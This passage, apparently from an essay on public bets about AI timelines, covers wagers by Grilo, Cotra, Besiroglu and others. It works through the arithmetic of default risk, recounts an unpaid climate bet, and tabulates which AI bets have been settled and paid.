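Grilo also has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or what they supposedly imply. In one version, he would pay $10,000 if the American unemployment rate averaged more than 8% in 2027, and receive $5,000 otherwise. The rate had been 4.0% in 2024, and his own median forecast for 2027 was about 4%. Anyone who thought the chance of exceeding 8% was above one in three should have accepted. The offer led to a $2,000 bet on the same threshold with David Manheim, which Grilo announced in September 2025. He described Manheim as a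 superforecaster, a term for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Someone can expect AGI by 2027 and still refuse such a bet, since companies may take years to replace workers, and it is often harder to agree on what short timelines imply than on odds.

Grilo also made the offer to Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts Chow and his co-authors had used in their work on interest rates. He asked whether any bet would be good for both of them, given that he could invest his money and she could take out a loan. Her predictions for 2026, first published on Planned Obsolescence, gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance of a permanent loss of control over AI. Someone who believes those figures should refuse to bet at even money that either event will happen. She had also named five tasks that AI probably would be able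 to do by December, including organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and five that it probably would not, such as organising a wedding for 100. She was about 80% sure of each prediction. By her own estimate, she would have broken even on average if she had risked four dollars to win one, so she and Grilo could have bet on any of the predictions he was less sure of.

No reply from Cotra appears, but her silence means very little, because the forum's staff had copied the post there with her permission and warned that she might not see the comments. She had already given dated forecasts with probabilities that anyone can score, which is what a challenger usually wants.

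Sceptics who pay upfront on a long bet risk not being repaid. For that reason, one EA Forum commenter who would gladly have bet against AGI by 2033 refused to prepay. Lending money for seven years to a stranger in another country, with no way to make him repay it, seemed no different from giving it away.

### Bets with missing records

Some bets in the table have little public record. Besiroglu bet Mike Knoop, who co-founded the software company Zapier and the ARC Prize for AI reasoning puzzles, about deep learning, in which developers train a large neural network on examples, and program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that solves the problem. In early 2025, traders on Manifold gave Besiroglu an 87% chance of winning. The stake and the result seem hard to find in public, so the bet counts toward Besiroglu's total but isn't evidence about whether losers pay.

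Hanson devised the markets that inspired much of this betting, but his one recorded wager on AI, the $3,000 bet with Fox, has no deadline and may not be settled in either bettor's lifetime.

When Barnett conceded his 2022 bets, a reader said that he had taken the offer too. Barnett replied that the reader had only said he was open to it, and that they had never finalised terms. The reader accepted this and said he cared more about the forecasting than the $1,000. This is the closest thing to a payment dispute in the record of AI bets, and it arose because the public offer didn't make clear whether a comment was enough to accept it.

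### A climate bet that the losers did not pay

Public bettors sometimes refuse to pay. In 2005 the British climate scientist James Annan agreed to a $10,000 bet with Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, solar physicists in Irkutsk who thought the sun drove the climate more than greenhouse gases did and expected solar activity to fall. The bet compared the average global surface temperature in 2012–2017 with the average in 1998–2003, using records from an American climate centre. The physicists would pay if the later period was warmer, and Annan would pay if it was cooler.

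The terms were very clear, and the starting period included 1998, an exceptionally hot year, which helped the Russians. The later period was still about a quarter of a degree Celsius warmer, so Annan won, but Mashnich and Bashkirtsev did not pay.

Annan had earlier tried to bet with Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at MIT who doubted the warnings about warming. By Annan's account, Lindzen wanted odds of 50:1, so that he would win $10,000 if the world cooled and pay $200 if it warmed. At those odds, he would break even with only a 2% chance of cooling. Annan received no money from Lindzen or the Russians, but he learned more about Lindzen's beliefs from his terms than about the Russians' beliefs from their signatures, because a bettor who may not pay can sign at any odds.

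The risk of default also changes the arithmetic. Suppose two people bet equal sums, one of them always pays, and the other fails to pay with probability *x* when he loses. The honest bettor then breaks even when her chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (2 − *x*).

To break even on average, someone making an even-odds bet needs a 50% chance of winning if the other side is certain to pay, about 53% if there is a 10% risk of default, and 67% if the risk is 50%. Someone as sure of warming as Annan could have taken the bet even with a 50% risk of default, but someone who thought AGI 60% likely by some date would expect to lose money at that risk.

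Annan's opponents lived in another country, worked in another field, and had twelve years to lose interest in the bet. A bad reputation among climate scientists in Britain or Japan could hardly hurt them. Most AI bettors have more to lose from defaulting, because their own readers would hear about it. MacAskill and Moll rely on this for their bet on growth, as Grilo does with Colbourn. Concern for reputation gives a stranger on the internet far less protection.

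### Who has lost, and who has paid

At least six public bets on AI now have a clear winner.

| Subject | Loser | Loser's stake | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks by 2026 and by 2030 (two bets) | Barnett and Besiroglu | $1,000 in all | One winner confirmed that both men paid |
| Olympiad gold, scored in bits | Christiano | None | He conceded |
| Olympiad gold, for money | Vassar | $500 | Not announced |
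| Five pictures | Vitor | $100 | Not recorded |
| AI market crash | Remmelt | $5,000 | Not recorded; the period ends in December 2026 |

The table lists Remmelt because of a calculation that he can no longer meet the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. The losers' stakes total $6,600, of which less than $1,000 has been publicly confirmed as paid. Nobody has reported a refusal to pay, though, and winners of $100 rarely post again to say that the money came, so most of the unconfirmed bets were probably paid without an announcement.

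Even a perfect record over so few bets would be weak evidence that future losers will pay. If 30% of losers refused to pay, there would still be a 49% chance that the first two both paid (0.7 × 0.7). The older public bets give some further evidence, since Ehrlich, Simon, Quiggin, Steyn and Henderson all paid when they lost. Annan's opponents did not, but nobody knows how common nonpayment is, because people remember and retell the famous bets.

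None of the six worried people in the first table has yet had to pay on a bet about AI, so their reliability in paying is untested. The first large test is Colbourn's €20,000 payment, due in January 2028. Yudkowsky's first deadline for a fixed sum, which he would owe Caplan, is two years later.

The side that expected more from AI won all six decided bets, but the way such bets settle exaggerates its success. A bet that AI will reach some level by a certain date ends as soon as AI reaches it, while a sceptic can win only at the deadline. If people made ten such bets, each lasting ten years, and AI reached five of the levels at even intervals, the enthusiasts would have won two bets after four years and the sceptics none, although each side would eventually win five. Vitor's and Remmelt's bets had fixed settlement dates, so early settlement cannot explain every loss.

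The record of forecasts differs from the record of bets. Of the 12 forecasts about 2025 that Taylor scored, including some by Musk, Amodei and Brundage, ten were false or mostly false, and nine of those had expected too much of AI. Taylor notes that people who expect a lot of AI are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future, so the sample leans towards them. Even so, a sceptic who had persuaded those forecasters to bet at even odds would have done very well. Barnett, Besiroglu and Vitor lost to people with much more modest expectations than Musk's, and the people who made the boldest claims hardly ever bet on them.

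The stakes are small too. Among the 11 people in the table who risked money, the median of each person's largest sum is $2,000, which is Marcus's. Simon and Ehrlich bet $1,000 on the price of five metals in 1980, or about $4,000 in today's money, which is about twice that median. Colbourn, Grilo and MacAskill made the bets of $10,000 or more, and in all three cases the money, or the winnings, was meant for charity.
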